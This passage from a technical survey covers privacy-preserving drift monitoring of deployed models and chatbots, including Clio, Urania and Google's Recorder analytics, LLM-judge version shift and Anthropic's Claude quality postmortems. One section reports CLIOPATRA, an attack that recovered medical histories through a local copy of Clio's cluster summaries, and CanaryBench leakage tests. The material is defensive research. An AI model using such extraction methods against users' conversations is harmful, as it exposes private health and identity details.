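Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García built the test to protect training from participants with faulty or malicious data. It compares participants with one another rather than with their own past, so it could flag a children's hospital that has not changed. It could also miss a change that affects every hospital equally. To detect drift over time, the server would have to compare each hospital's successive models, and random variation in training would add to the difference. They propose responding to an alarm by removing the participant from training or grouping it with similar ones. Removal makes sense if the participant is an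 attacker, but the server can't tell an attacker from a hospital whose patients have changed using the weights alone.

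## Monitoring chatbots and other systems that handle free text

A junk filter is easy to monitor with counts, because users either correct an output or leave it alone. Chatbot conversations don't fall into such clear categories. Two people can ask for the same thing without using any of the same words, and one chat can move from a recipe to a tax return. A predefined list of topics has no category for uses that nobody expected. A histogram of words doesn't need such a list, but it measures vocabulary rather than meaning.

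Free text is also more revealing than a count, since one sentence about an employer and an illness may identify its author. Questions put to a chatbot seldom have a single correct answer, so operators often have no equivalent of the correction rate. Clio, Urania and Google's Recorder system all use language models to turn text into something an operator can count or summarise. They differ in who can read the text and how they protect the results.

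### Clio: summaries, clusters and audits

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic already stores the text, so Clio limits only what its analysts see. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names and other identifying details.
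2. Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means groups similar summaries into clusters, often thousands of them.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
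6. A model acting as auditor removes descriptions that still contain private information.

To test Clio's usefulness, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. For artificial chats about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. The researchers supplied the topic names in these tests, so the results don't show that Clio would find the same categories by itself. They also checked clusters by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

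In a leakage test on 5,000 real conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

Finding no leaks is limited evidence that Clio's descriptions protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster when they estimate Clio's costs. At that size, 5,000 conversations would form about 50 clusters, and finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%. The auditor may also miss the same details as the models that wrote the descriptions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

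They chose this approach because formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich descriptions. There is no obvious way to add a little noise to a sentence.

### Urania: descriptions written from noisy keywords

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, avoid adding noise to sentences by adding it to everything the writing model sees. Their system, from Google Research, also starts by summarising each conversation and converting the summary into numbers. It then differs from Clio:

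1. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200.
4. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
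5. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

Processing a differentially private result further cannot weaken its guarantee, provided that nobody uses the original data again. The last model receives no conversations, so the guarantee holds whatever it outputs. The total ε is the sum of the values used for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts, plus any used to build the keyword list.

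Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. They also asked a language model which system's description fit a conversation better. The total ε in this table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered | Urania's description preferred |
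|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The private algorithm found fewer usable centres, and some were so badly placed that no conversation belonged to them.

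The preferences for Urania are weak evidence of quality, because they barely changed while coverage fell to about a ninth. When the language model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private description mentioned Russian language support, but Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would detect this loss of detail more often than the model did.

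A leakage test of Urania used sets of 100 artificial conversations, and half of the sets included one sensitive medical conversation. A simple detector used the descriptions each system produced to predict whether a set contained that conversation. The area under its ROC curve was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the non-private system, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 200 runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the results don't establish that Urania leaked less. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

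*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) overstates its guarantee in claiming that it makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data. Even at a total ε of 5, one conversation can make an output up to 148 times as likely. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so it weakens to ε = 100 for a user with 20 conversations.

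### Recorder: labels counted inside protected hardware

Google's Recorder app transcribes speech on Pixel phones. The developers want to know what people record, for example whether they make reminders or capture business meetings. Google Research describes a system that answers this without letting Google's staff read the transcripts:

1. Phones whose owners have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone" encrypt some transcripts and upload them, along with a list of the processing steps they permit.
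2. Inside a trusted execution environment, Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B assigns the transcripts to topics.
3. A program in the same protected environment counts the topics, adds noise and releases only the noisy histogram.

The published histogram has a user-level ε of 1. An analyst can change the question the model is asked without weakening this guarantee, because the noise protects the counts whatever the labels mean. Even a question designed to single out one person would reveal little about them.

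In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain two conditions behind this. First, the model processes one upload at a time and the software resets it afterwards, so one person's text can't influence another person's label. Second, the system treats each upload as a separate unit of privacy, so the guarantee covers a user only if their phone sends one upload per histogram. If a phone sent one every day to a weekly histogram, ε for the user would rise to 7. Google plans to let the system regroup uploads by user, so that the guarantee no longer depends on the upload schedule.

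Neither publication gives the accuracy of Gemma's labels or the result of a leakage test. A leakage test is less important for the histogram than for Clio because the histogram has a formal guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover the side channels described earlier. The noise is unlikely to be the main source of error. If 10,000 users each contribute one label, the noise in each topic's count has a standard deviation of only 2.8, while a model that mislabels 5% of transcripts puts 500 of them under the wrong topic.

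### Why a minimum group size is not a formal guarantee

Clio's minimum cluster size follows the k-anonymity idea of releasing information only about groups of at least k people. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how well this protects cluster descriptions. Mehta planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings.

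When the cluster descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 leaked at least one planted string. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. After these changes, no planted strings leaked. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but the conversations in those 32 still contained 93% of the planted strings, so most of the dropped clusters were small.

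Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but the counts suggest that removing the strings mattered more than the size limit. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and only two such clusters had not leaked in the first run. If the clusters and quoted examples were the same in both runs, the size limit alone would have left at least 30 of the 32 descriptions leaking. However, the filter was designed with knowledge of what the planted strings looked like. A real description could identify someone by their job and home town, which neither the filter nor Mehta's test would catch.

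Clio does not deliberately quote conversations, so these leak rates don't apply to it. But the experiment shows that a large group gives no protection if its description repeats a detail from one member.

A minimum cluster size can reveal information even when the cluster's description is harmless. Suppose a system publishes every cluster with at least 25 conversations, and an observer knows of 24 about a rare illness. If the cluster appears, someone else must have asked about it. The probability of publication is 1 if that person asked and 0 if not, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. Urania avoids this by adding noise to the cluster size before applying the threshold.

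Fake conversations can make a group look larger than it is, so Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues consider minimum group sizes suitable only when users can trust whoever runs the processing. Differential privacy protects a user even if every other contribution is fake.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) demonstrated these weaknesses in practice in *CLIOPATRA*, recovering the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio, despite its group-size limit and auditor. Anthropic, which now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights", opened it to some outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot and published cluster descriptions from their work. Outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not assume a strong enough attacker.

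### The case for accepting informal protection

Using a system like Clio can still be reasonable. At its strongest privacy setting, Urania missed more than 90% of the topics, so it may also miss the failure that monitoring is meant to find. Running Clio also gives a company no new access to conversations it already stores. If only a few analysts see the descriptions, a leak in them exposes far less than letting those analysts read the chats would.

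Clio can also find patterns that nobody listed in advance. It revealed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. But this is not evidence for the private version of Clio, because in safety investigations Anthropic switches off the size limit and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

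The case is weaker when the operator publishes the descriptions, because anyone can then study them and nobody can withdraw them. Knop and Liu add that protection based on a model's behaviour may fail when the model changes. An operator who relies on such protection would have to repeat the leakage tests after every update. For public releases, a noisy histogram of broad topics is safer, though it gives less detail.

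### Looking for drift in successive histograms

All three systems produce usage statistics that could support drift detection, but none of their publications demonstrates it. Clio's interface shows how the make-up of a cluster has changed over time and can colour clusters by growth rate. Anthropic ran Clio to look for unexpected uses after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. These runs led to action against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how quickly Clio would detect a known change or how often it would raise a false alarm. Urania's experiments used a fixed collection of chats, and Knop and Liu leave its use on a continuing stream to future work. Google published a single Recorder histogram, with no earlier one for comparison.

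A drift monitor based on these systems could collect the topic of one randomly chosen conversation from each of 10,000 users every week. If medical questions rose from 4% to 6% of these conversations, their count would rise from 400 to 600. The difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of about 31 from sampling and 4 from privacy noise at ε = 1, so a rise of 200 would be obvious. The coordinator could apply the same distances, tests and sequential detectors to the topic counts as to any other histogram.

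The categories have to stay the same from week to week. If the operator runs k-means again each week, a cluster about headaches may merge with one about sleep, and the histogram will change even if the users' questions have not. With Urania, fresh privacy noise would also move the centres. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping the reference period's clusters and assigning new conversations to them. A new topic then has no cluster of its own, so the operator should also count conversations that are far from every centre.

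Minimum sizes distort the series as well. With a minimum of 25, a topic that grows from 20 conversations to 30 looks new. A new topic that starts with five conversations and doubles every week stays hidden until the fourth week.

A less visible source of false change in Google's system is the limit on how many categories one upload may affect, which the system can set automatically from a random part of the data. If the limit rises from one category to two between weeks, the totals can rise without any change in use. A drift monitor should therefore keep the limit, the labelling model and the question put to that model fixed, or start a new reference period whenever one of them changes.

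### Scores from a language-model rater

A topic histogram can reveal covariate shift, but not whether the answers have become worse. To track answer quality, an operator can have a language model rate each conversation, for instance on whether the user seems frustrated or whether the answer is accurate. The coordinator then counts the ratings. Google Research suggests running such a rater inside the trusted environment to check Recorder's summaries, but gives no results.

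A rater makes mistakes, and a change in its mistakes can look like drift. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are poor. The rater flags 80% of the poor answers and 1% of the good ones, so it flags about 5% of all answers. The rater's developer then releases a stricter version that still flags 80% of the poor answers but flags 4% of the good ones. The share of answers flagged rises to about 8%, although the chatbot and its users have not changed.

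Real updates can have much larger effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares adjacent versions of several models on the same written proposals. When the researchers changed only the model, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new version also gave 93% of all proposals the same score. In a drift monitor, such an update would first cause a sudden false alarm. The monitor might then miss real drift, because small changes in quality don't show up when nearly everything gets the same score.

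*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking the rater against a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The operator measures the gap between the rater's scores and the human ones at the start, then has the rater score the same examples again during monitoring. Because the examples and human scores never change, only a change in the rater can change the gap. With 300 such items, including 15 poor answers, the rater in the example above would initially flag about 15. The stricter version would flag about 23, so the operator would know to suspect the rater.

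If the flagged share rises among live conversations but not among the fixed examples, the chatbot or its data has probably changed. The check does not reduce users' privacy if the examples are artificial or come from volunteers. However, a fixed set becomes less representative as people find new uses for the chatbot. For example, a rater can still be accurate on last year's coding questions but misjudge answers about a programming language released last month.

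A fresh sample covers new material. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a rater that checks automatically written explanations of product recommendations. Each week, people review about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer products, where drift is most likely. The reviewers can also notice when the scoring rules themselves no longer fit. But if people and the rater agree less on a fresh sample, either the rater or the material may have changed, so the operator needs the fixed set too. Fresh samples of private chats are also harder to obtain, because someone has to read the chats. The operator would need volunteers, which would introduce opt-in bias.

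### Complaints as an informal monitor

Unprompted complaints from users are another way to monitor chatbots. Users can report a failure that no engineer thought to measure, and they may choose to share the conversation in which it happened. Two episodes at Anthropic show how well complaints work when other checks fail, though both involved changes to the model rather than drift in users' data.

#### The faults of 2025

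Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. On August 5, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more faults began in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

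Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

The early signal was weak because so few requests went to the wrong servers. Suppose users normally complain about 5% of answers, and about 30% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only to 5.2%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection would need about 74,000 answers to find this rise. If 16% are misrouted, the complaint rate is 9%, and about 225 answers are enough. Anthropic handles far more than 74,000 requests, but ordinary changes in who complains and why could easily hide a rise of 0.2 points.

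The fault also affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on its production systems and better tools for investigating feedback that preserve privacy. The postmortem does not mention Clio,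 although the system had existed since 2024.

#### The Claude Code failures of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 |
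| An instruction to keep responses short | April 16 | April 20 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. As in 2025, Anthropic at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to keep responses short, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

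The main difference from 2025 is that Anthropic made two of the changes on purpose. It knew that the lower reasoning setting slightly reduced performance, but misjudged how much users would mind. A better drift detector would not have settled that, because it depends on users' preferences. An earlier alarm could have helped with the bug, though, because engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

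Complaints help a company detect drift only if it takes them seriously. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic implied in its early messages that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of a failure's size, because publicity can prompt more people to complain.

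Some users collected better evidence than complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, which are actions Claude Code takes, such as reading or editing a file. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code without studying it first. Anthropic's explanation does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

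Such behaviour would be easy to monitor privately. Each user's software could pick one session a week and report 1 if Claude edited a file before reading it, and 0 if not. The coordinator would get a rate like the phone classifier's correction rate without collecting any code or conversation, or waiting for users to complain.

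## Setting alarms, finding the cause and responding

A weekly rate or distance is useful only if the operator decides in advance what level should trigger an investigation. That level should depend on the number of tests as much as on the precision of each one. Suppose 100,000 phones are split by language and region into 50 groups of 2,000, and the coordinator tests each group's correction rate once a week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test. It runs 50 × 52 = 2,600 tests a year, so it should expect 26 false alarms even if nothing changes. If four groups drift that year and the coordinator catches all four, 26 of its 30 alarms are false.

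### Choosing the threshold

As with the small groups earlier, the operator can divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests (the Bonferroni correction). Allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm over one week leaves 0.1% for each test, but allowing 5% over the whole year leaves only 0.0019%. The correction works even if the groups' results are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary.

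The operator can find the matching alarm level by simulating weeks without drift:

1. Draw the number of corrections that 2,000 phones would produce at a true rate of 5%.
2. Add Laplace noise of the same scale as in the real system.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm at the level that only the permitted share of results exceeds.

The table shows the results for noise added once to each group's total. The detection columns give the chance of catching a group's rise from 5% to 8% in a single week.

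| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a year | Alarm level, ε = 1 | Detection, ε = 1 | Alarm level, ε = 0.1 | Detection, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 6.2% | over 99% | 7.2% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 6.6% | 99% | 8.4% | 34% |
| 0.0019% | 0.05 | 7.1% | 92% | 10.3% | 1% |

At ε = 1 the strictest correction weakens the monitor only slightly, but at ε = 0.1 it makes the monitor almost useless for groups of this size. The operator would then have to merge groups, accept more false alarms or accumulate evidence over several weeks with a sequential detector.

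The simulation has to include the privacy noise to avoid the false alarms that Raj and colleagues warned about. An operator who ignored the noise at ε = 0.1 would set the 1% alarm level at 6.2% and get about 200 false alarms a year instead of 26. Using a bell curve with the right standard deviation is not enough either, because Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. At the strictest setting, the bell curve would put the alarm level at 8.5% instead of 10.3%, making false alarms about 36 times as common as intended.

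Published simulations show the same problem. *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data* (2019) compared an exact private test of a single proportion with a bell-curve approximation. The exact test's false alarm rate stayed very close to the intended 5%, but the approximation's rate exceeded 5% when the true proportion was small, as a correction rate usually is. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) found that a similar approximation gave too many false alarms when comparing two proportions at strict thresholds. *Simulation-based, Finite-sample Inference for Privatized Data* (2023) gives a general method that ranks the real result among simulated ones. With R simulated weeks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so the strictest setting in the table needs at least 51,999 simulated weeks.

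Holidays, news and app releases make real weeks vary more than simulated ones, so the operator can also replay totals from stable past weeks. If those totals already contain privacy noise, adding it again would set the alarm level too high.

A large fleet also needs a minimum effect size, because its tests can detect very small changes. With all 100,000 phones pooled, a 1% test raises the alarm at about 5.16%. An operator who would act only on a rise of at least one percentage point can test whether the rate exceeds 6% instead of 5%, which moves the alarm level to about 6.17%. In a group of 2,000 phones, the same minimum effect size combined with the yearly correction raises the alarm level at ε = 1 from 7.1% to 8.3%. The monitor would then catch a rise to 8% in only about 30% of weeks.

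### A test of common detectors

Many monitoring tools use fixed thresholds without this kind of calibration. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five detectors raise false alarms when they run every day. The tests used Adult Income, a public table of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Each simulated run lasted 30 days and drew daily batches of 50 to 500 records from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each run five times. In separate runs, Singh gradually shifted the ages by 5 to 20 years.

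The table gives each detector's average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm, and the share of drift days on which it raised an alarm after the 20-year shift.

| Detector | False alarms, batches of 50 | False alarms, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
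| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Classifier that tells old data from new | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

PSI, a standard measure in credit scoring, adds up (p − q)·ln(p/q) over a feature's bins, where q is a bin's share in the reference period and p its current share. Singh used ten bins and the industry's usual threshold of 0.2. With 50 records, sampling alone gives a feature an average PSI of about 0.18, which could explain why at least one of the 14 features exceeded the threshold every day. Privacy noise also raises PSI. At ε = 0.1, it would add roughly 0.3 to the PSI of a ten-bin histogram from 500 phones.

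The study is less informative about corrections for multiple tests. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables give identical counts with and without it. The corrected threshold is also given as 0.007, when for 14 features it should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Even one test a day at a 5% false-alarm rate should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, more than the tables show for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test without correction. The "uncorrected" version of that test may therefore have already included a correction.

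### The window argument

Even with a calibrated threshold, analysts must choose which periods to compare. Suppose the correction rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 5% to 8% over 30 weeks. With 100,000 phones, the difference between neighbouring weeks is about as large as its standard error, so a test would usually not detect it. The difference is 1.5 points between the first 15 weeks and the last 15, and about 3 points between the first week and the last.

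*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) concludes that drift detection is ill-posed. Whether a detector reports drift depends on how the data is divided, and choosing the right division would require knowing the underlying distributions. The result usually can't be checked, because real data streams have no record of when they drifted. Retraining on recent data often improves accuracy whether or not the data has drifted, so better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that drift occurred.

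They also compared classifiers on 11 recorded data streams. One was an adaptive random forest, which replaces individual decision trees when its built-in detectors report drift. Another was an ordinary random forest without a drift detector, which they retrained at fixed intervals on all the data so far. When both could update only at those intervals, the ordinary forest was more accurate on 8 of the 11 streams. A forest that they never retrained did much worse on most streams, so updating clearly helped, although detecting drift often did not.

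One reply is that a monitor can target a specified change instead of drift in general. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test whether a model's average error since monitoring began exceeds its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper limit for the original error and a lower limit for the average since then, and raise an alarm if

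lower limit for the average error > upper limit for the original error + tolerance

The limits stay valid however often the operator checks, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen bound. The method assumes nothing about when or how the data changes.

This gives the question a definite meaning, but the averaging window still affects the detection delay. If the error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 8%, the average since the start takes 26 weeks to reach 6%. Restarting the average every month shortens the delay but adds tests.

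The experiment with random forests is also weak evidence about phones. Its classifiers received the correct answer for every case and were easy to retrain, while a junk filter's operator has few labels and may need an alarm to know that retraining is worthwhile. If a software fault caused the errors, retraining could even teach the model to expect faulty data. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that drift detection is not pointless, and want it to identify where and how data changed. Their argument is convincing against an all-purpose drift alarm but much weaker against a test of whether the correction rate has exceeded 6%.

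### What a fair benchmark needs

Detectors are also hard to compare without known drift dates. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, solve this by inserting drift into real data. They shuffle a recorded stream to remove any existing drift, then change the data from a random point onwards. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes within a fixed number of observations after the change, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset. To avoid tailoring a detector to its test data, they tune it on the other datasets.

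Researchers tested 14 detectors on seven datasets with four kinds of change, each in sudden and gradual forms, and repeated every test 50 times. Even the two most consistent detectors, SEED and STEPD, had average F1 scores of only 0.24 to 0.61 for sudden changes. GMA caught at least 97% of changes, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false. It still had the best average F1 rank for one kind of gradual drift, so a ranking alone can hide an unusable false-alarm rate. A detector that used only the inputs scored 0.98 when features were suddenly swapped, but zero when the correct labels changed.

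In the benchmark, every correct label arrives immediately, and shuffling removes the seasonal and weekly patterns that can cause false alarms in practice. A fair test of private monitors would have to keep those patterns, delay the labels, let participants join and leave, and give every method the same ε for the same unit of privacy.

### Harmless shifts and silent failures

A correct drift alarm may not indicate harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 14 datasets with known shifts. They called a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which split the datasets into seven harmful and seven benign. On one benign dataset, Adult Income, accuracy improved by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm almost every time.

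Their own detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on new data while still answering a set of labelled examples correctly. If this is unusually easy, the original predictions were probably uncertain. The detector compares the result with repeated trials on unshifted data, as in the simulated weeks above. With one of two models, it detected at least 99% of cases on six of the seven harmful datasets. But it also raised an alarm at least 92% of the time on two of the benign ones.

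Nguyen and colleagues explain why no monitor of inputs alone can track harm perfectly. A change in inputs alters accuracy only if it changes the share of cases that the model gets wrong, but the monitor responds to other changes too. For example, if the junk filter always handles newsletters correctly and users start to receive more of them, the inputs drift while the error rate falls.

Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found both failures when they added random noise to test data. On a consumer spending survey, their drift detector raised an alarm on every batch, although the area under the model's ROC curve hardly changed (from 87.00% to 86.99%). On COMPAS, a benchmark for predicting reoffending, a test that checked features one at a time missed a subtle change in age. The model's false-positive rate for the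 protected group rose from 37.84% to 44.50%, while its accuracy for that group fell by less than a percentage point.

In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), an input-drift detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% flagged 43% of the data windows in a harmless case and only 13% in a case where the model's performance had severely degraded. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), two standard tests of a feature gave no reliable alarm as its relation to the outcome gradually weakened, although the classifier's precision fell substantially. An operator should therefore treat input drift as a reason to check performance, but should not take its absence as proof that the model still works.

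### Finding the cause without raw data

After an alarm, the coordinator can break the correction rate down by software version, region and type of input. Suppose 40% of phones have a new version of the app and a correction rate of 12.5%, while the rest remain at 5%, which makes the overall rate 8%. The likely cause is then a model change in the new version. This comparison is most reliable if the operator released the new version to randomly chosen phones, because people who update early may receive different messages. The operator can also run a fixed set of artificial messages through both versions, which uses no private data.

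If the rise affects every version but only one region, a change in the messages is more likely. A breakdown by feature can narrow down the change, for example to messages with links. But the feature alone doesn't reveal the cause, as with the earlier drop in visits by younger users. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model for a music service whose records show less listening. Either people are listening less, or a failed link between two database tables has replaced their activity with zeros.

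Leest and colleagues measured how much assuming the wrong cause affects estimates of the model's current F1 score made without labels. One method assumes that the population changed, so it gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. Its average error was 0.01 when listening habits had really changed, but 0.16 when the tables had failed to link. A method that assumes a recording fault had errors of 0.41 and 0.05 in the same two cases. When both problems occurred together, the two methods had errors of 0.11 and 0.36, both worse than the 0.06 from assuming that the score hadn't changed.

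The engineers therefore need direct evidence from the data pipeline, such as a record of failed links. Phones can also report whether a message had missing or malformed fields, which is a yes-or-no answer like the correction report.

#### Federated feature attribution

Another approach is to measure how much the model's performance depends on each feature. *Explainable Federated Learning*, by Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, adapts a method called SAGE to do this. The method hides a feature by replacing its values with random ones from other records, measures how much the model's loss increases, and averages this increase over different combinations of the other features. The features' averages add up to the difference between the loss with every feature hidden and the loss with none hidden.

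Each participant computes these values on its own data, and the server averages them. To detect drift, the server also compares the spread of the participants' losses with the spread in recent rounds. The spread matters because opposite changes can cancel in an average. In one artificial example, a feature became more important for some participants and less important for others, while its average importance stayed the same.

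Jagtani and colleagues report that their framework reduced the average detection delay by roughly 25% across four datasets, and that the federated values differed from those computed on pooled data by about 8.5% on average. Their detailed results cover six datasets and give an average delay of 1.9 training rounds, compared with 3.0 for CUSUM. These delay averages exclude changes that a method missed. Comparing each feature's average importance before and after the alarm identified the responsible feature better than comparing the spread of its importance, but neither was reliable on a dataset of credit records.

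The experiments used 4 to 10 participants, five runs per dataset and artificial drift. They did not include differential privacy or secure aggregation, and the server used each participant's separate values. The reported delay therefore doesn't apply to a private version. Stable attributions don't prove that a model is safe. In the experiments by Zafar and colleagues, a related method's list of important features stayed largely the same while false positives rose for the protected group.

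#### Labels from volunteers

The volunteer panel described earlier can show whether errors have increased or users are just correcting more of them. With 1,000 labels in each period, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16% is about four times its standard error.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by using a second model to predict the answers for unlabelled cases. They use the true labels to estimate how wrong the predictions are, and correct the average accordingly. In one experiment, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The error exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when it used the labels alone. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The improvement is modest, and the experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A phone could run the second model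 locally, but its reports would still need privacy protection, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the method with privacy noise.

### The privacy cost of each question

Follow-up questions add to users' privacy loss, just as weekly reports do. *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a way for participants to trace faults together, and the messages this method uses also add to the privacy loss.

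Suppose the coordinator uses ε = 0.3 for a breakdown by app version, 0.3 for one by phone model and 0.3 for counts of malformed messages. Each alarm then adds 0.9 to the privacy loss of every user who answers. If all users answered after each of the 26 false alarms, each would lose 23.4 over the year, on top of the loss from the weekly reports. If only the flagged group answers, the average user is affected by about one false alarm every two years.

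The coordinator can reduce privacy loss by publishing one noisy table that covers versions and phone models together. Adding up its cells gives the breakdown by either one, although the noise adds up too. The coordinator can also put each question to a different tenth of the phones. Each user's privacy loss then doesn't grow with the number of questions, but the sampling error is about three times as large as when every phone answers. The operator should set a limit on total privacy loss before the first alarm and begin with evidence that adds nothing to it, such as release records and artificial test messages.

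### Deciding what to do

Research on detecting drift offers little guidance on how to respond to it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) discusses recent methods for telling harmful shifts from benign ones and notes that none includes a response protocol. Retraining after every alarm is a poor default. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 combinations of models and detectors and found a significant link between the number of correct alarms and the model's error in 14 of them, with more correct alarms accompanying higher error in 12 of those 14.

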